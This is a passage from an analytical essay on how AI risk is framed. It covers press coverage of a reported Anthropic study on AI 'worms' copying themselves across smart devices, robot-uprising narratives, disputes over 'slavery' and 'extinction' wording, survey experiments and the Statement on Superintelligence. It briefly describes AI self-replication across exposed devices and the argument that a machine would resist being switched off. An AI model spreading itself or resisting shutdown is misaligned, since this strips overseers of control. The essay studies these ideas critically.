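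Consciousness doesn't explain how connected devices would lead to enslavement or extinction. Mirai's creators hijacked hundreds of thousands of devices without a conscious machine, and a conscious thermostat could still only turn the heating on and off. Balkam was asking a question, not making a prediction, and he mentioned that American regulators wanted companies to build better security into their products. Weak security is closer to what has happened since. He also repeated an estimate of 50 billion connected devices by 2020, more than twice the number IoT Analytics counted at the end of 2025.

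### Headlines about the October 2026 study

Eleven years later, Anthropic gave reporters an experiment with household devices to write about. The company's own title said that AI models "may be capable" of copying themselves without a data centre. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) replaced "may" with "will", although the article itself says only that worms "may soon" be able to break in.

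Other outlets worded the claim more carefully. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* both reported a possibility, which fairly describes Anthropic's forecast. But "could soon" leaves out how much the most complete test relied on a separate server and on devices left open. Gulf News explains near the end that Anthropic had not shown a rogue system spreading between real household devices, which someone who read only the headline would miss.

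The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* mentions a "smart fridge" under its headline. The coverage describes tests on television boxes, computers and simulated Android devices, but not on a fridge. Almost everyone owns a fridge, and it is easier to picture than an exposed debugging connection, so the story feels more personal than the evidence warrants.

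Two reports made the danger easier for readers to judge. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* explains that the researchers had made the hacking easy, and quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that AI brings "unprecedented speed and scale" to an existing risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran points out that nobody had independently verified the work. He thinks the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their hacking.

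Some of the dramatic language came from Anthropic rather than from reporters. The company wrote that it expected "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware". It also had a commercial interest, since it had announced days earlier that it would bring its models and engineers to companies that protect power grids and water systems. That interest is a reason to check its claims, but critics can see how limited the tests were because Anthropic published the details.

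CBS News attached a video to its story. Judging by the video's web address, it shows a safety advocate calling for serious oversight if AI threatens humanity with extinction. A visitor to the page could therefore go from reading about an infected oven to hearing about human extinction without learning how one might lead to the other, much as in Balkam's article.

### Robots and slave revolts

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Čapek took it from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lord, including the Bohemian villagers in Klein and Ogilvie's study of serfdom. *Robota* itself comes from a word for slave. In the play, a factory makes artificial people out of synthetic flesh and sells them as workers. Its scientists give them nerves that feel pain and experiment with making them more irritable. The robots rebel and kill everyone except one man,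 whom they spare because he works with his hands.

The robots then discover, too late, that they cannot reproduce, because another character has burned the formula for making them. They need the last man to rediscover it. Čapek had noticed the problem of self-sufficiency.

The play ran for 184 performances in New York from 1922, and "robot" gradually replaced "mechanical man". The word originally meant a slave owned by people, so the warning that robots will enslave people reverses the roles.

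Samuel Butler had already used the language of slavery for workers who served machines in 1863. The anarchist Emma Goldman wrote of "machine subserviency" in an essay first published in 1910 and reprinted in Goldman (1917), *Anarchism*. She thought that workers who spent their lives tending machinery in large, centralised factories were less free than their ancestors had been under a king. Goldman blamed private property and the people who profited from it, and did not think the machines had wishes. Her concern is therefore closer to Wiener's warning about machine owners than to Warwick's human farms.

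Several scholars trace the fear of a robot uprising to real slavery. According to Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*, the genre that Butler and Čapek shaped "grew directly out of 19th-century anxieties about slave reprisals". In *The Robot Uprising*, Gregory Hampton of Howard University tells the podcaster Molinsky that the uprising story has more to do with anxieties over slavery than with robots.

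In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about science, places *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* in the history of slave revolts. She observes that people who lived in ease did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving machines muscle power raised no question about how to treat them, but giving them minds might. She argues that if enslaved people were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be too.

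Dihal and Stephen Cave also noticed that films based on slave revolts tend to cast the machines as White. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that White culture "can't imagine being taken over by superior beings" who resemble races it has called inferior. If she is right, these films borrow the plot of a slave revolt but hide who revolted. Not everyone tells the story as a warning. Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, recalls a 1983 dance record by the Detroit duo Cybotron that celebrates the machines' victory.

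In *Decolonising AI Narratives with Kanta Dihal*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Dihal says the contest for supremacy between people and machines is "very much an Anglophone Western narrative". She says older philosophies in Japan and China treat humans as one kind of intelligent being among many, so a new kind need not be a rival.

This history may explain why the story is so familiar, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true, since a fear with a shameful origin can still be justified. The argument that a machine would resist being switched off doesn't depend on culture or require a grievance. The history is more useful for showing how the popular picture differs from the technical one. Čapek's robots rebel partly because they suffer, so kinder treatment might have prevented the revolt. The superintelligence MIRI describes would kill people because they were in its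 way, so treating it kindly would not help.

### Whether "slavery" is the right word

Many people think comparing dependence on software with slavery insults those who have been enslaved. Owners in the Americas sold people, whipped them and took away their children. Forced labour continues, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were subjected to it in 2021. Calling a delivery app or a navigation system a slave master uses this suffering to make a much smaller complaint sound urgent.

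Defenders of the word can reply that it has a second, exact meaning, which is domination in Pettit's sense. The American lawyer John Dickinson used it this way in the 1760s when he wrote that people taxed without their consent were slaves. He meant that Parliament could take whatever it liked from them, even if it took very little.

Dickinson owned slaves when he wrote that. In 1775 the English writer Samuel Johnson asked why the "loudest yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers. Johnson's jibe shows how easily someone can use the political meaning of slavery while ignoring people who are literally enslaved, though it does not refute the definition.

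The reply is sound as philosophy, but most people who see "slavery" in a headline will think of chains. A writer who means unchecked power can say "domination", which keeps the meaning and loses only some of the shock. Even then, the writer has to say who has the power and why nobody can check it. If the writer says only that "technology" enslaves people, a court or parliament can't tell whom to restrain.

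### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics also object to the word "extinction". In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes the editors' complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Some critics distrust the motives behind the warnings. A writer in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat is much less of a burden on AI companies than dealing with the harm they already cause. AFP reports nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic and OpenAI stir up fear to get government rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Both accusations could be true, since a company could want rules for future models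 and none for the products it sells today.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Critics who claim, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI would have to show that it does, and that the extra money draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting boom made people worry about extinction.

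Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

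Three groups of participants saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

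Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, though it should have fallen if the distraction argument were right.

The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without an adjustment, three or four of the hypotheses would probably have looked true by chance even if all 69 were false. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and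 had people rate every statement instead of a random selection.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, consistent effect on individuals but can't rule out a small one. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a newspaper reader might see such headlines every week for years. They were also paid volunteers from a survey website, chosen to balance gender and political views but not to represent either country's population.

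The ratings also don't force a choice. Someone can give bias and extinction nine points each, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the study counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible, a claim nobody has tested as directly as distraction in individuals.

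*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online essay, goes further, arguing that a person who worries about one danger from AI usually worries more about the others. The small rise in the first experiment fits this claim, but the later results do not clearly confirm it. The essay objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing the study. If anything, the phrase makes the finding more credible, since she was evidently not trying to promote talk of extinction.

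Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate extinction to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But campaigners have a professional interest in finding messages that frighten more people, and such messages are not necessarily more accurate.

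### What surveys ask

How much public fear of AI a poll finds depends partly on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked roughly 5,000 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. The question does not mention extinction or loss of control, so a teacher worried about homework and someone who expects a machine takeover would give the same answer.

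The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, released a poll of Americans on AI development in October 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 73% wanted robust regulation and 64% wanted developers to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, which a summary posted under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes as "fast, unregulated development".

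Few people are likely to choose an option with "unregulated" in it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow from the poll. Someone who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but with government inspectors, would also reject the status quo and be counted in the 95%. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for waiting, and is still a clear majority.

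### How each wording favours a remedy

If the town whose water pumps run on remote software let one company's AI agent operate them, a local newspaper could describe the danger in several ways, all of them true.

If the council is warned that hackers could flood people's homes, it will probably change the passwords, replace pumps whose software can't be updated and make sure the valves still turn by hand. These remedies, of the kind Schneier favors, work against criminals as well as AI. The council can adopt them without settling what a superintelligence would want, but the town would still depend on the company.

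If the newspaper writes about the engineers who are losing their jobs, readers will think of labour law. A union might demand retraining, or a right for staff to overrule the agent. Such rules would not fix a weak password, but they could also preserve the skills needed to run the pumps without AI, a safety benefit that the word "jobs" does not suggest.

Suppose it says instead that the town is at the company's mercy. The council might then look for a second supplier, insist on a right to end the contract, or buy the system. Those steps limit concentrated power and make sense even if the company has always behaved well. However, two suppliers could be as careless about security as one.

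If the story were about human extinction, the council could do little, because it can't limit the capability of AI models that developers in another country build. Governments would have to act, probably together. Even if they stopped the development of more powerful models, the town would still have the same pumps, passwords and contract.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, proposes one remedy for several of these fears. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". In the announcement, Hardin lists the dangers, from people losing their economic role, freedoms, dignity and control to threats to national security and "even the possibility of human extinction".

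That list lets people with very different worries sign the same text. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Daron Acemoglu, who helped build the economic model of forced labour. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that would "turn us all into slop junkies", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of extinction.

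Listing lost freedom and extinction together does not show that the first leads to the second. Either could happen without the other, and claims about them would need different evidence. The list does suggest that a person can have reason to oppose superintelligence without believing it would kill everyone.

The demand for public support also addresses a complaint about domination. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity "if this is OK". Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, requiring public support would stop a few companies from imposing it on everyone else. The Statement does not specify how much support would be enough, or whether people outside the countries building the systems would have a say.

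Signatories also described the remedy differently. The text uses the word "prohibition", but Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible, because the prohibition would work like a safety test if developers could meet its conditions within a few years, but would be a permanent ban if they never could.

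The Statement applies only to AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It would not get a television box patched, help a courier challenge the closure of his account, or stop a government from ruling through cameras and drones directed by less capable AI.
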